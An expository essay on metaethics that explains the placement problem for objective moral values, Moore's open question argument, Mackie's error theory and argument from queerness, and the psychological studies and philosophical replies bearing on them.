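# How objective moral values could fit into a scientific view of the world

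## The problem of finding a place for moral values in nature

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what morality is, rather than what it requires. One of its central questions is what in the world could make a moral judgment true. Hardly anybody doubts that torturing an animal for fun is wrong, and it seems that it would stay wrong even if everyone came to enjoy it. A physiologist can describe the torn tissue and the signals in the animal's nerves, and a psychologist can describe its pain, the torturer's amusement and a bystander's disgust. But wrongness appears in neither description, and it is hard to see what further measurement would reveal it.

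The placement problem is to say where moral properties, such as wrongness and goodness, belong in a world that consists of what science describes. The philosopher Frank Jackson calls it the location problem. Huw Price (1997), in *Naturalism and the fate of the M-worlds*, counts morality as one of four areas of human thought that the rise of science seems to threaten, along with meaning, the mental, and modality (what is possible or necessary).

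The problem arises from two beliefs, each popular on its own. One is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. A fact is objective, or stance-independent, when nobody's beliefs, desires or attitudes make it true. The wrongness of driving on the right in Britain is not stance-independent, because it would vanish if people there settled on the other side of the road. A realist thinks that no such change of mind could make torturing an animal acceptable. A stance-independent fact can still depend on mental states such as the animal's pain, because pain is not an opinion about the torture. Heathwood (2013), in *Reductionism in Ethics*, likewise classifies minimizing suffering as a stance-independent property of an act, and having the approval of an ideal observer as a stance-dependent one.

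The other belief is naturalism, the view that everything that exists is natural. Together the two beliefs entail that moral facts are natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) calls this inference the Basic Argument and gives it as the reason so many philosophers start out sympathetic to moral naturalism, the form of moral realism that takes moral facts to be natural facts. But wrongness does not look like anything scientists describe. A person who holds both beliefs has to give up realism, give up naturalism, or show that wrongness is something scientists already describe in other terms.

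### Why philosophers accept naturalism

The most common reason for accepting naturalism is the success of science. Empirical methods have helped explain one subject after another, and many philosophers suspect that they work so well because some version of naturalism is true. This argument is inductive, so success in astronomy and biology does not prove that nothing exists beyond the reach of such methods. Non-naturalists think ethics is one of the exceptions.

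A second reason comes from physics and physiology. David Papineau's *Naturalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) traces how scientists' views changed about what can cause a physical event. The mechanical philosophers of the early seventeenth century allowed only collisions between particles. Newton's physics allowed other forces, and his early followers added mental and vital forces to gravity and magnetism. In the mid-nineteenth century physicists accepted the conservation of energy, which meant that any such special force had to obey strict laws. Twentieth-century research on nerve cells found no physical effects that ordinary physical forces could not explain. By the 1950s most scientists had stopped believing in separate mental or vital forces, and many philosophers accepted the causal closure of the physical, the doctrine that every physical effect has a fully physical cause.

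Closure gives an argument for naturalism about anything that moves matter. Suppose a decision makes an arm rise. By closure, its rising also has a complete physical cause. Unless all our actions have two independent causes, each sufficient on its own, the decision must be a physical event or consist of physical events.

Papineau notes that the argument applies directly only to things that have physical effects, and moral facts may have none. A philosopher could therefore accept closure and still believe in moral facts beyond nature, as long as those facts have no physical effects. But that philosopher would have to explain how anyone could know about them, since human knowledge of the surrounding world depends on sense organs and brains, which are physical.

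The third reason is economy. Heathwood describes a requirement, similar to Occam's razor, that we have reason to believe in a thing only if we need it to best explain what we observe. Electrons meet this requirement, unlike rain gods. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral facts also fail it. The requirement is open to dispute, though, and philosophers who reject it have much less reason to be suspicious of moral facts.

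### What "natural" means

The problem cannot be stated precisely without a definition of "natural," and philosophers disagree sharply about how to define it. In *Moral Non-Naturalism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Ridge lists eight ways of defining a natural property and declines to choose among them.

On the simplest definition, natural properties are whatever the natural sciences study. But then a property that no scientist ever happened to discover would not count as natural. Changing "study" to "could study" avoids this problem, but the definition then needs an account of what makes a property fit for scientific study, and that account would determine which properties are natural.

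In 1903 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who set the terms of the modern debate, proposed a different test, by which a property is natural if it can exist by itself in time. C. D. Broad objected that a penny's brownness and roundness are clearly natural but cannot exist in this way, and Moore gave the idea up.

Other philosophers count a property as natural if it gives things causal powers. This definition fits the closure argument well, but supernatural properties may also qualify as natural under it, because a god, if there were one, could cause things too.

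Still others define natural properties by how we learn about them, as the ones that we can know only through experience. Oddly, a view that sounds like naturalism can then count as non-naturalism. Russ Shafer-Landau holds that natural facts entirely constitute the moral facts, yet he calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks we know moral truths through intuition and reflection. Some critics reply that he is a naturalist who has mislabelled his view, but his label is correct if natural properties are those we can know only through experience.

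A workable compromise, close to the usual definition, is to call a property natural if it is of a kind that broadly scientific methods can find and study, including psychological properties. Heathwood fairly objects to such definitions that a property's being natural should explain why science can study it, not the other way round. There is also no agreed account of which methods are scientific. This vagueness rarely matters, because the properties that naturalists usually propose to identify with goodness, such as pleasure or the satisfaction of desire, are natural on any reasonable definition. It matters more when a philosopher claims that goodness is a natural property that only moral words pick out, because that claim depends largely on whether our ways of finding out about goodness count as scientific.

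### Supervenience, reduction and identity

If two acts of cruelty match in every natural respect, with the same pain, motive and consequences, it makes no sense to say that one is wrong and the other is fine. Philosophers say that the moral supervenes on the natural, meaning that two things cannot differ morally without differing in some natural way. The dependence runs in only one direction, since a theft and a betrayal can be equally wrong but have little else in common. According to Heathwood, no doctrine in metaethics has wider support, though a few philosophers reject it.

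Supervenience means that moral and natural differences go together. It does not explain why they do, or imply that moral properties are natural properties. Reduction is the stronger claim that a moral property is the same as, or consists wholly in, a property we can describe in non-moral terms. The standard example is the hedonist's claim that goodness is pleasure. Heathwood points out that reduction requires more than identity, because identity runs both ways and reduction is supposed to run only one way, from the moral to something else. The identity claim is still the core of any such theory.

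People often accept both reductionism and naturalism about moral properties, but they can accept one without the other. Someone who thinks that being obligatory is the same as being commanded by God reduces a moral property to a supernatural one. The basic properties of physics are natural but do not reduce to anything else, and some naturalists think the same is true of moral properties.

Identity claims come in two kinds. "A bachelor is an unmarried man" is an analytic identity, true by meaning, so anyone who understands the words can see that it is true without investigation. "Water is H2O" is a synthetic identity, which chemists had to discover. People used the word "water" competently for thousands of years without knowing what water consisted of, and they could not have found out by reflecting on the word. The expressions "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance.

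Analytic naturalists hold that a moral word means the same as some complicated description in non-moral words. Synthetic naturalists deny this but still hold that moral properties are natural properties.

### Moore's open question argument

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that goodness cannot be identified with anything else. He compared "good" with "yellow". A physicist can tell us which vibrations of light make us see yellow, but those vibrations accompany the colour and are not what we mean by the word. Similarly, all good things may share some other property, and Moore thought that part of the job of ethics was to find out what it is. Treating that property as goodness itself is the mistake he called the naturalistic fallacy.

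His case that it is a mistake is known as the open question argument. It runs as follows when the proposed meaning of "good" is "pleasant".

1. Suppose that "good" means "pleasant".
2. Then to ask "This is pleasant, but is it good?" is to ask "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?" Anyone who understands the words can answer at once, just as anyone can answer "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" The question is closed.
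3. But the question about goodness is open. A person can understand it perfectly and still wonder about the answer. The torturer's fun is pleasant for the torturer, and we can sensibly ask whether there is anything good about it.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
5. The same test defeats every other natural property that anyone might propose.
6. So goodness is not identical with any natural property.

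Moore also considered the more sophisticated proposal that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. We can clearly ask whether it is good to desire to desire a certain thing. On this proposal, that question would mean whether we desire to desire to desire to desire the thing, but Moore observed that a person who asks it has nothing so complicated in mind.

Moore then concluded that goodness is a simple property, unique and indefinable. He argued that if "good" cannot be defined, it either stands for something simple or means nothing, and it must mean something because everybody understands the question "Is this good?" On this view, pleasure could still be good, just as an orange is yellow without being the same thing as yellowness.

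Moore's name for the mistake, the "naturalistic fallacy", has caused trouble ever since. Ridge notes that the mistake is not limited to naturalists, since Moore also accused people who define goodness in terms of God or some reality beyond the senses. It is also not a fallacy in the usual sense of a bad form of inference. A person who argues "this is pleasant, so it is good" may be leaving out the premise that whatever is pleasant is good, and a non-naturalist could accept that premise. Moore came to regret much of his presentation. In *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, Sinclair (2019) quotes him admitting that his writing on the point was "a mass of confusions", though he still thought it contained a core that was "true and important".

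### How much the argument proves

W. K. Frankena made the classic objection, which concerns step 3, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy* (*Mind*, 1939). If a hedonist sincerely believes that "good" means "pleasant", then for that hedonist the question whether pleasant things are good is closed, even if it feels open to other people. Moore needs the question to be open, in the sense that the meanings of the words don't settle it. But claiming this amounts to claiming that the hedonist's definition is wrong, which is what Moore set out to prove, so his argument begs the question.

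Ridge sets out a way to repair Moore's argument. Moore's defender can start from the weaker claim that such questions seem open to people who are competent with moral words, which a hedonist can accept without giving up hedonism. The defender then argues that the best explanation for this is that the questions are open and none of the proposed definitions is correct. Sinclair discusses a similar version from Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton, who count a question as open if we can easily imagine what it would be like to dispute it. They say this establishes only a presumption against definitions of "good", because our sense that the definitions leave something out could be an attachment to an illusion.

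In this form the argument no longer begs the question, but it is only as good as the explanation it offers, and there are rival explanations. One is that the meanings of words may not be obvious to the people who use them. For a long time many philosophers took "knows" to mean "has a justified true belief". Heathwood remarks that counterexamples refuted this view, cases of justified true belief that were plainly not knowledge. Nobody refuted it by observing that one can wonder whether a justified true belief is knowledge, although by Moore's standard that would have been enough. Ridge draws a comparison with grammar. Fluent speakers follow rules that they would not recognise if a linguist wrote them down, so they can wonder whether a correct statement of such a rule is right. He also gives a reason to doubt the comparison, which is that people who agree about everything else seem able to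 disagree intelligibly about morals but not about grammar.

Expressivists explain differently why the question "It is pleasant, but is it good?" seems open. They hold that moral judgments express attitudes or plans and do not fundamentally describe properties, so a person can admit that a thing is pleasant without having decided whether to favour it. An error theorist, who thinks that moral words are meant to refer to special properties that do not exist, can also explain the openness. So even if Moore showed that every definition of "good" fails, he would not have shown that goodness is a simple non-natural property. Ridge judges that over the following decades Moore's argument helped opponents of moral properties at least as much as it helped believers in non-natural ones.

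The most damaging criticism is that step 6, a conclusion about properties, does not follow from step 4, a conclusion about words. Before modern chemistry, a competent speaker could have asked "This is water, but is it H2O?" The question was open even though water is H2O. If goodness is related to some natural property as water is to H2O, the open question argument cannot refute the identity, since nobody is claiming that the two expressions mean the same. Sinclair explains that Moore missed this because in *Principia Ethica* he took the meaning of a word to be the thing it stands for, which ruled out two words with different meanings standing for the same thing.

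On the standard view, Moore's argument therefore threatens definitions of moral terms but not discovered identities. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral naturalism reports that metaethicists commonly think the argument has no force against naturalism as such unless someone can substantially extend it. Most still think it works against analytic naturalism, though analytic naturalists have replies. *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy*, a defence of part of Moore's case by Susana Nuccetelli and Gary Seay, gives nearly the same account of current opinion.

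The verdict allows synthetic naturalists to look for an identity between moral and natural properties, but it does not supply one. The comparison with water is also weaker than it first appears. Chemists could see and pour water before they investigated what it consisted of, and Heathwood points out that nothing in ethics obviously corresponds to that first step. Later versions of Moore's argument rely on the power of moral facts to give us reasons, and they are meant to apply to discovered identities too.

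### The four kinds of answer

Responses to the placement problem fall into four groups. Some philosophers deny that there are any objective values to place. J. L. Mackie, for example, argued that moral judgments are meant to describe such values and are therefore false. Moral naturalists identify moral properties with natural ones, either by analysing moral language or through empirical inquiry. Non-naturalists hold that moral properties exist in addition to natural ones and are neither natural nor supernatural. A fourth group rejects the demand to find a place for moral values in nature. Expressivists reject it because they think moral judgments are not meant to describe the world, while others think moral truths can be established by moral argument alone, without support from a theory of what exists.

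Professional philosophers are split. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to English-speaking philosophers around the world, and 1,785 responded. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. On a separate question about naturalism in general, 50% favoured naturalism and 31% non-naturalism. In addition, 1,024 people answered a more detailed question about morality. They could endorse more than one option, so the first column below adds up to more than 100%.

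| View of morality | Accept or lean towards | Endorse this view alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% | 24.2% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% | 17.7% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Error theory | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Other | 17.9% | |

Naturalist realism leads with less than a third of the respondents. Non-naturalism is only five percentage points behind, a strong showing for a view that many philosophers once thought had ended with Moore. Constructivists, in third place, believe in moral truths but hold that they depend on the attitudes or reasoning of agents, so they agree with Mackie that there are no objective values. The survey had no separate option for philosophers who believe in moral truths but reject the demand to find a place for them in nature.

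## Error theory and Mackie's argument from queerness

Error theory is the view that moral judgments are meant to describe objective values, but that no such values exist. Bertrand Russell held a view of this kind in 1922. The textbook chapter *Error theory* quotes his remark that our ethical judgments all claim objectivity and that this claim, "to my mind, makes them all false". The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie later gave the theory its name, and he set out the best-known arguments for it in the first chapter of *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977).

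That chapter opens with the sentence "There are no objective values." Mackie uses "value" broadly, so his claim covers duties, obligations and vices as well as goodness. R. M. Hare doubted that the issue was real. He imagined two worlds whose people care about exactly the same things, one with objective values built into its fabric and one without, and he could see no difference between them. Mackie replied that a difference appears when people's concerns change. If there are objective values, a person can come to care about something by finding out that it is valuable. Otherwise, only the person's feelings change, and nothing in the world makes the new feelings correct. Mackie added that universal agreement would not make values objective either, because even if everyone prized honesty, that would still be a fact about people.

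His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who make ordinary moral judgments claim, among other things, that something is objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing is objectively prescriptive.
3. So that claim is false.

Something is prescriptive in this sense if it directs people to act, and objectively prescriptive if it does so whatever anyone thinks or wants. In Mackie's phrase, a good end would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. Harvard University's *Lecture 2* (2018), a handout for a metaethics course, compares the argument with one against phlogiston, a substance early chemists believed in. If phlogiston existed, it would be stored in all flammable bodies and released when they burn. Nothing fits that description, so there is no phlogiston. In both arguments, the first premise is about what people mean and the second is about what the world contains.

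Only the second premise matters for whether objective values exist. Mackie needs the first to show that ordinary moral thought contains a mistake. If people turned out never to claim that anything is objectively prescriptive, the first premise would be false, but Mackie could still be right that there are no objective values.

### What would be strange about an objective value

Mackie defends the second premise in a few pages, and philosophers disagree about what he found strange. *The Argument from Queerness*, a reference entry, breaks his case into several sub-arguments.

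One part of Mackie's argument concerns motivation. Plato thought that philosophers who knew the Form of the Good, his name for goodness itself, could safely hold unchecked power, because this knowledge alone would make them pursue what is good, whatever else they wanted. Ordinary facts don't motivate people in this way. Knowing that a drink contains sugar, for example, affects the choices only of people who already want sugar or want to avoid it.

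Another version of the argument concerns reasons. Mackie's example is Samuel Clarke, an eighteenth-century English philosopher who believed in necessary relations of "fitness" between situations and actions, so that a situation could itself demand a certain response. A person might recognise such a demand and feel no inclination to obey it. The demand would still be strange, because it would give people categorical reasons, which apply to them whatever they want. "Go to bed now" is normally advice for someone who wants a decent night's sleep, and the speaker should withdraw it if the listener has no such desire. But nobody withdraws "Don't murder children" on learning that the listener enjoys murdering them. Richard Joyce, himself an error theorist, gives this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*. He thinks the argument about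 reasons is probably the more charitable reading of Mackie. It also fits Mackie's later statement that objective prescriptions would give reasons "independent of that agent's desires or purposes".

Mackie nevertheless allowed that a stranger's agony can give me a reason to help even if I have no desire to. But he thought we can legitimately say this only because of an institution, by which he meant a practice with rules that its members enforce, such as chess or promising. A chess player must not move a rook diagonally, even if they want to, and human practice fully explains why. As Joyce explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mackie rejected only requirements that are supposed to hold independently of all institutions, and he thought that moral thinking is full of them.

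Mackie also asked what could connect an act's wrongness to its natural features, such as its cruelty, and how anyone could detect objective values without a special faculty unlike our other ways of knowing things. This last worry depends on the earlier ones, since we would need a special faculty only if objective values were strange properties.

### Why people would believe in values that do not exist

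Because Mackie denies that there are objective values, he must explain why so many people believe in them. His main answer comes from David Hume, who wrote that the mind has a "great propensity to spread itself on external objects". A fungus disgusts us, and we come to think of foulness as a quality of the fungus itself. Similarly, Mackie thought, we condemn an act and then treat its wrongness as something we found in it. In *Patterns of objectification*, Joyce suggests that this account might support error theory independently of the argument from queerness, and perhaps better.

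Mackie adds a social explanation. Communities need to control how their members treat one another, and people take a demand more seriously if they think its authority doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. Children absorb such demands without learning where they came from. Mackie also adopts a suggestion from Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued in 1958 that talk of moral obligation makes little sense without a belief in divine law. People may have continued to think of morality as a law after they stopped believing that a god had made it.

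Mackie needs these explanations only to show how belief in objective values could be widespread even if there are no such values. They do not show that the belief is false. We can also explain psychologically why people believe that snakes are dangerous, and many snakes are. The explanations are plausible, but they are sketches, and Mackie offered no experimental or historical evidence for them.

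### What Mackie concluded

On the standard reading, Mackie concluded that nothing is right or wrong. On this reading, his first premise is a claim about what moral words must refer to, so a moral obligation would have to be objectively prescriptive to exist. Since nothing is objectively prescriptive, there are no moral obligations, just as there is no phlogiston.

According to this conclusion, often called moral nihilism, nothing has a moral status. It therefore does not imply that everything is permitted, because being permitted is a moral status too. Some sentences containing moral words would still be true, such as "It is not the case that stealing is wrong."

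Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, argues that the standard reading is mistaken. On his interpretation, Mackie believed that moral values exist but depend on our desires, goals and decisions, and the "error" was only the assumption that they are objective.

Much of the evidence comes from Mackie's wording. By Berker's count, Mackie states 46 times that there are no objective values and 14 times that there are no objective moral values, but he never writes that there are no moral values. When he introduces the term "error theory", he says that moral judgments include an implicit claim to objectivity, and he calls that claim false, not the judgments themselves.

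Mackie also accepted "moral subjectivism" as a name for his view, which is an odd label for nihilism. He held that his view followed from the doctrine that "This is right" means "I approve of this". But that doctrine implies that many moral judgments are true, because people do approve of things. So if Mackie's view was nihilism, he made an obvious logical mistake in thinking that it followed from the doctrine.

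In the rest of the book, Mackie argues for particular views about right and wrong. Gilbert Harman joked that it was almost as if Mackie had shown that God does not exist and then gone on to consider whether He is wise and loving. But Mackie wrote that morality "is not to be discovered but to be made". On Berker's reading, Mackie was consistently asking which principles would best serve people's concerns if they adopted them.

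Berker admits that two passages fit his reading badly. In one, Mackie calls his view "moral scepticism". In the other, Mackie considers the claim that value statements cannot be true or false, and says only that it invites misinterpretation. If he believed in subjective values, he should have called it wrong.

Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, develops a related interpretation by Victor Moberger, on which moral words already have an error-free use. Ridge compares the word "lucky". It can mean that a gambler has done better than anyone could have expected, which is sometimes true, or that the gambler has a lasting quality that makes future wins likely, which is never true. We can drop the second use and keep the first. Ridge thinks Mackie wanted us to treat moral words similarly, by giving up the claim to objectivity. In an earlier book, Mackie had written that ethics needed "conceptual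 reform".

Tammo Lossau disagrees with both sides in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms* (2022). Mackie wrote in 1977 that the assumption of objective values belongs to the "basic, conventional" meaning of moral terms. In an earlier work he had defined the basic meaning of a sentence by how things must be for the sentence to be true. If he still used the phrase that way, a sentence that assumes objective values could not be true without them. But he introduced the remark with "I do not think it is going too far to say", which is too tentative for a central thesis. Lossau concludes that Mackie took no position on whether every moral statement mistakenly assumes objective values, because his case against such values did not require one.

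Lossau's view best explains the hedging, and it is compatible with Berker's most important point, that Mackie believed in values made by humans. It remains unsettled whether an ordinary sentence such as "Stealing is wrong" can be true on Mackie's view. The history of chemistry has precedents for both answers. Chemists stopped believing in phlogiston when they rejected the theory behind it, but they kept believing in atoms after learning that atoms can be split, although the word originally meant something indivisible. Later error theorists, including Joyce and Jonas Olson, treat wrongness like phlogiston, as something that does not exist.

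### Whether ordinary people treat morality as objective

The first premise is partly a claim about how people think, and psychologists have tried to test it. In the first experiment in *The psychology of meta-ethics* (Goodwin and Darley, 2008), 50 Princeton undergraduates rated how strongly they agreed with 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. They also classified each statement as true, false or an opinion. The experimenters then picked statements on which each student had a strong view, including two ethical ones, and told the student that someone else disagreed. The student had to say whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether possibly neither of them was.

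Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 to 3. Students scored 3 if they called a statement true and said anyone who disagreed with it was mistaken. Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and matters of taste 1.34. Of 100 responses about ethical statements, 50 were fully objectivist.

A second experiment used 76 participants and replaced the choice between truth and opinion with a simpler question, whether there can be a correct answer as to whether the statement is true. Ethical statements now scored 2.60 and factual ones 2.70, too small a difference to be statistically reliable. These averages seem to support Mackie, but participants' answers varied enormously from one ethical issue to another:

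| Ethical statement | Called it true (experiment 1) | Said there can be a correct answer (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 61% | 83% |
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam is wrong | 58% | 83% |
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 54% | 79% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 36% | 51% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 8% | 17% |
| Abortion is permissible | 2% | 22% |

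Strength of agreement does not fully explain this. Students agreed almost as strongly that anonymous giving is good as that robbing a bank is bad, but they were much less willing to call the statement about giving true. Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment and 9 of the 76 participants in the second gave the same kind of answer to all eight ethical statements.

Goodwin and Darley's measure can also count relativists as objectivists. Someone who thinks that each culture makes its own moral truths would say that a fellow American who disagrees is mistaken, and the measure would treat that answer as objectivist. In the six studies reported in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues found that participants gave objectivist answers about people from their own culture, but more relativist ones as the other party's culture or way of life became more foreign.

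In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to fix such problems. They surveyed 172 Americans, some recruited online and some from a college in South Carolina, and analysed the answers of the 117 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Participants first learned the difference between making a moral judgment and making a claim about the nature of morality. They then chose among theories, metaphors and comparisons for morality in general, and interpreted disagreements about particular issues. If they said that only one of two people from the same culture could be right, they next considered people from different cultures, and then people to whom God had given different commands.

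Objective moral truths were denied in 77% of answers to questions about morality in general and 89% of answers about particular issues. The most popular views made moral truth depend on the culture or the individual. Only 13% of the general answers and 8% of the particular ones favoured objective moral truths that do not depend on God. No participant consistently gave objectivist answers, while half consistently denied objective moral truths. When Pölzler and Wright rescored the particular disagreements in the older way, ignoring the follow-up questions, the objectivist share rose from 11% to 40%.

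The study probably overstates how much people reject objectivity, because it offered more anti-realist than realist options. On the question that presented six complete theories, four of them anti-realist, 68% of participants chose an anti-realist theory, and random choice would have produced 67%. Participants were not simply guessing, since 30% chose one anti-realist theory and only 4% chose another, but the 68% total alone is little evidence that people reject objectivity. The study also left out extreme cases such as murder or rape, about which people may be more objectivist.

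Later research has not settled the matter. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, adjusted an earlier design involving an alien, for example by varying whether the alien could understand the harm, and found high rates of objectivism about harmful acts. They argue that people are objectivists about harm that they see as unjust. *Moral progress, knowledge and error* (2024) reports the opposite tendency, even among philosophers and philosophy students. Participants attributed less objectivity to moral progress, knowledge and error than to scientific progress, knowledge and error, and at most slightly more than in matters of convention or personal preference. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025), propose that people's answers partly signal how tolerant they are, which would help explain why the answers change with the issue and the social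 setting. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, question whether participants interpret what they are asked in the way researchers intend.

It seems safe to conclude that people do not consistently describe morality as objective when researchers ask them about it. This counts against the first premise if the premise is meant to cover every moral judgment. A defender of Mackie can reply that the premise concerns what people are committed to when they judge and argue, which they may not recognise when they fill in a survey. The realist David Brink has similarly said that his appeal to common-sense morality is not a prediction about a Gallup poll. The reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence of its own, and Pölzler and Wright report that early attempts to measure people's less reflective views also suggest that most people are not objectivists.

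The experimenters also asked participants whether moral truths are objective, but not whether those truths would give everyone a reason to act, which is the other half of what Mackie meant. On this evidence, Mackie may have been right about some people and some moral issues. If he was, and if the second premise is also true, a limited error theory would be true of those judgments.

### Whether moral facts must motivate

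Brink's reply to the second premise, first published in 1984, starts from the amoralist, a person who knows that stealing is wrong and does not care. If such a person is possible, knowledge of moral facts does not motivate by itself. It motivates most people because they care about acting morally. On this view, known as externalism about moral motivation, moral facts are no more motivating in themselves than facts about sugar, and realists can drop Plato's picture as an exaggeration.

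Internalists, who think sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation, doubt that amoralists are possible. Hare suggested that people who call an act wrong without being at all moved may mean only that others call it wrong. Michael Smith gave a different argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Suppose a friend convinces me that I ought to vote for a different party. If I am a good person, I will normally become motivated to vote that way. An externalist must explain this change by a standing desire to do whatever is right, but Smith thinks good people care directly about things like fairness and other people's welfare. Externalists answer that good people can have both kinds of concern. They also point to depression, which can remove someone's motivation to act on their moral opinions while leaving the opinions intact.

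Even if the internalists are right, Mackie gains little. Internalism is a claim about moral judgments, which error theorists agree that people make. If judging an act wrong always makes a person somewhat reluctant to do it, that is a fact about human psychology that would hold even if there were no objective values. To show that the values themselves are strange, Mackie has to claim that knowing a value motivates people in a way that merely believing in it would not. Few realists today need to accept that, so the argument about motivation is the weakest part of his case.

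### Whether there are categorical reasons

The amoralist does not refute the argument about reasons, because he may have a reason not to steal and simply ignore it. Brink extends his reply to this argument. He thinks that moral requirements apply to people whatever they want, but that whether someone has a reason to comply depends on that person's desires or interests. Philippa Foot made a similar point about etiquette in 1972. The rule that a formal invitation should get a formal reply applies even to guests who think it silly, but it does not follow that they have a reason to obey it.

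The comparison with etiquette shows that a requirement can apply to people without giving them a reason. But human practice explains the authority of etiquette, as Mackie would agree, and a realist cannot explain objective wrongness that way. Olson also objects that giving reasons is part of the concept of a moral requirement. If a torturer could truthfully say "This is wrong, but I have no reason at all to stop," much of what people care about in morality would be missing. Realists who follow Brink avoid Mackie's argument by accepting this result.

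Other realists hold that categorical reasons exist. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit imagined someone who does not care about avoiding future agony. Parfit thought it obvious that this person still has a reason to avoid it, and that the reason comes from what agony is like. Bernard Williams rejected categorical reasons in general. He described a man who treats his wife badly and would not change even if he knew all the facts and thought clearly about everything he cared about. Williams accepted that we can call the man cruel or selfish, but he could not see what we add by insisting that the man has a reason to be nicer.

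The two cases support opposite conclusions, but neither proves its conclusion. A follower of Williams can say that almost anyone who vividly imagined future agony would come to care about it, so the reason still depends on a desire. Parfit's defenders answer that the reason exists whether or not the desire would appear. Error theorists have no general proof that such a reason is impossible. It would also be unfair to demand that realists explain categorical reasons in terms of desires.

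### Reasons for belief

In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo gives a more ambitious defence of categorical reasons, based on reasons for belief. Someone who has excellent evidence that the earth is warming has a reason to believe it, however inconvenient the conclusion. Cuneo argues that such reasons have the same features that error theorists find objectionable in moral facts. People ought to follow them regardless of their desires, and can rightly be criticised for ignoring them. If these features rule out moral facts, they also rule out facts about what we have reason to believe. Cuneo holds that there are facts about what we have reason to believe, and concludes that the argument against moral facts must fail.

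Olson accepts the comparison in *Moral Error Theory* (2014) and denies the reasons for belief as well. He objects only to irreducible reasons. He accepts reducible ones, which a rule, role or desire fully accounts for. For example, a chess player has a reason not to move a rook diagonally, and a person who wants coffee has a reason to visit the café. An irreducible reason would favour an action or a belief, and no rule, role or desire would fully account for it. Olson thinks there are no such reasons, either for action or for belief. On his view, it can still be a fact that one proposition is evidence for another, and people engaged in reasoning can still break its rules, but there is no irreducible reason to follow those rules or to believe what the evidence supports.

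Critics are wrong that this makes error theory self-defeating. Olson cannot say that there is an irreducible reason to believe the theory, but it could still be true, and the arguments for it sound, without such a reason. Olson's real difficulty is that many people are more confident that evidence gives them reasons than they are of any premise in the argument from queerness. They can sensibly keep the reasons and reject a premise.

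In *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), Bart Streumer goes further than Olson and defends an error theory about all normative judgments, including judgments about reasons for belief. He argues that nobody can fully believe this theory, because believing something requires taking there to be a reason to believe it, and anyone who understands the theory sees that it implies there is none. He regards this as an advantage, since our failure to find the theory convincing is then no sign that it is false. That is correct, but it removes only one objection. Streumer still has to support the theory with arguments whose premises are more plausible than the claim that evidence gives us reasons.

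Error theorists about morality alone have a less drastic option: they can reject Cuneo's comparison. Heathwood has suggested that having a reason to believe something may simply be a matter of its being likely given one's evidence. "It is very likely to be true, but is there any reason to believe it?" sounds confused, whereas "It would relieve terrible suffering, but is there any reason to do it?" sounds like a real question, though a callous one. If Heathwood is right, reasons for belief are unmysterious facts about probability, while categorical reasons for action may still be strange. This is a promising answer to Cuneo, but it depends on an open question argument about reasons for action. Like Moore's original argument, it shows a difference in meaning but does not rule out the discovery that reasons for action are identical to natural facts.

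### Whether strangeness is evidence

Mackie wrote that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". Mark Platts replied in 1980 that the world contains many peculiar things, such as neutrinos and aardvarks, and that scientists do not stop believing in them for that reason. Numbers raise a similar worry because they also seem very unlike physical objects. Mackie took the comparison seriously and answered that empiricists could explain our knowledge of numbers. Numbers also differ from objective values in that they do not prescribe actions.

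Some philosophers think objective prescriptions are barely intelligible, not just unusual. Richard Garner observed that it is hard to make sense of a demand without someone who makes it. Mackie did not hold this view. Although he was an atheist, he thought a God who made human beings for a purpose could make objective prescriptions intelligible. If God's existence would vindicate the idea, it cannot be self-contradictory.

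It is therefore better to treat the argument as resting on experience. Nothing else that we have securely established makes demands on people independently of their desires and practices, so we have some reason to start out doubtful that anything does. Similarly, a report of an animal unlike any known species deserves more suspicion than a report of a new beetle. But good evidence can overcome such suspicion. Experiments convinced physicists, for example, that measurements on widely separated particles can be correlated in ways that no earlier theory allowed.

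The strangeness of objective values only raises the amount of evidence that realists need. To conclude that there are no such values, Mackie must add that this evidence is missing, so his argument is largely one from economy. He partly supports it with his separate argument from relativity, which starts from the fact that cultures disagree about matters such as monogamy. He finds it more plausible that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies than that some societies have better access than others to the moral facts about marriage. Together with his account of how we project our feelings onto the world, this suggests that we can explain moral beliefs without supposing that any of them describe objective values.

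A realist can reply that objective values do explain some of what we observe, or that we can be justified in believing in things that explain nothing. Olson and Streumer also have trouble appealing to economy, because they cannot say that we have an irreducible reason to prefer theories that assume fewer things. They can say instead that such theories are more likely to be true. The history of science gives that claim some support for theories about causes, but it is much less clear that the claim holds for theories about reasons.

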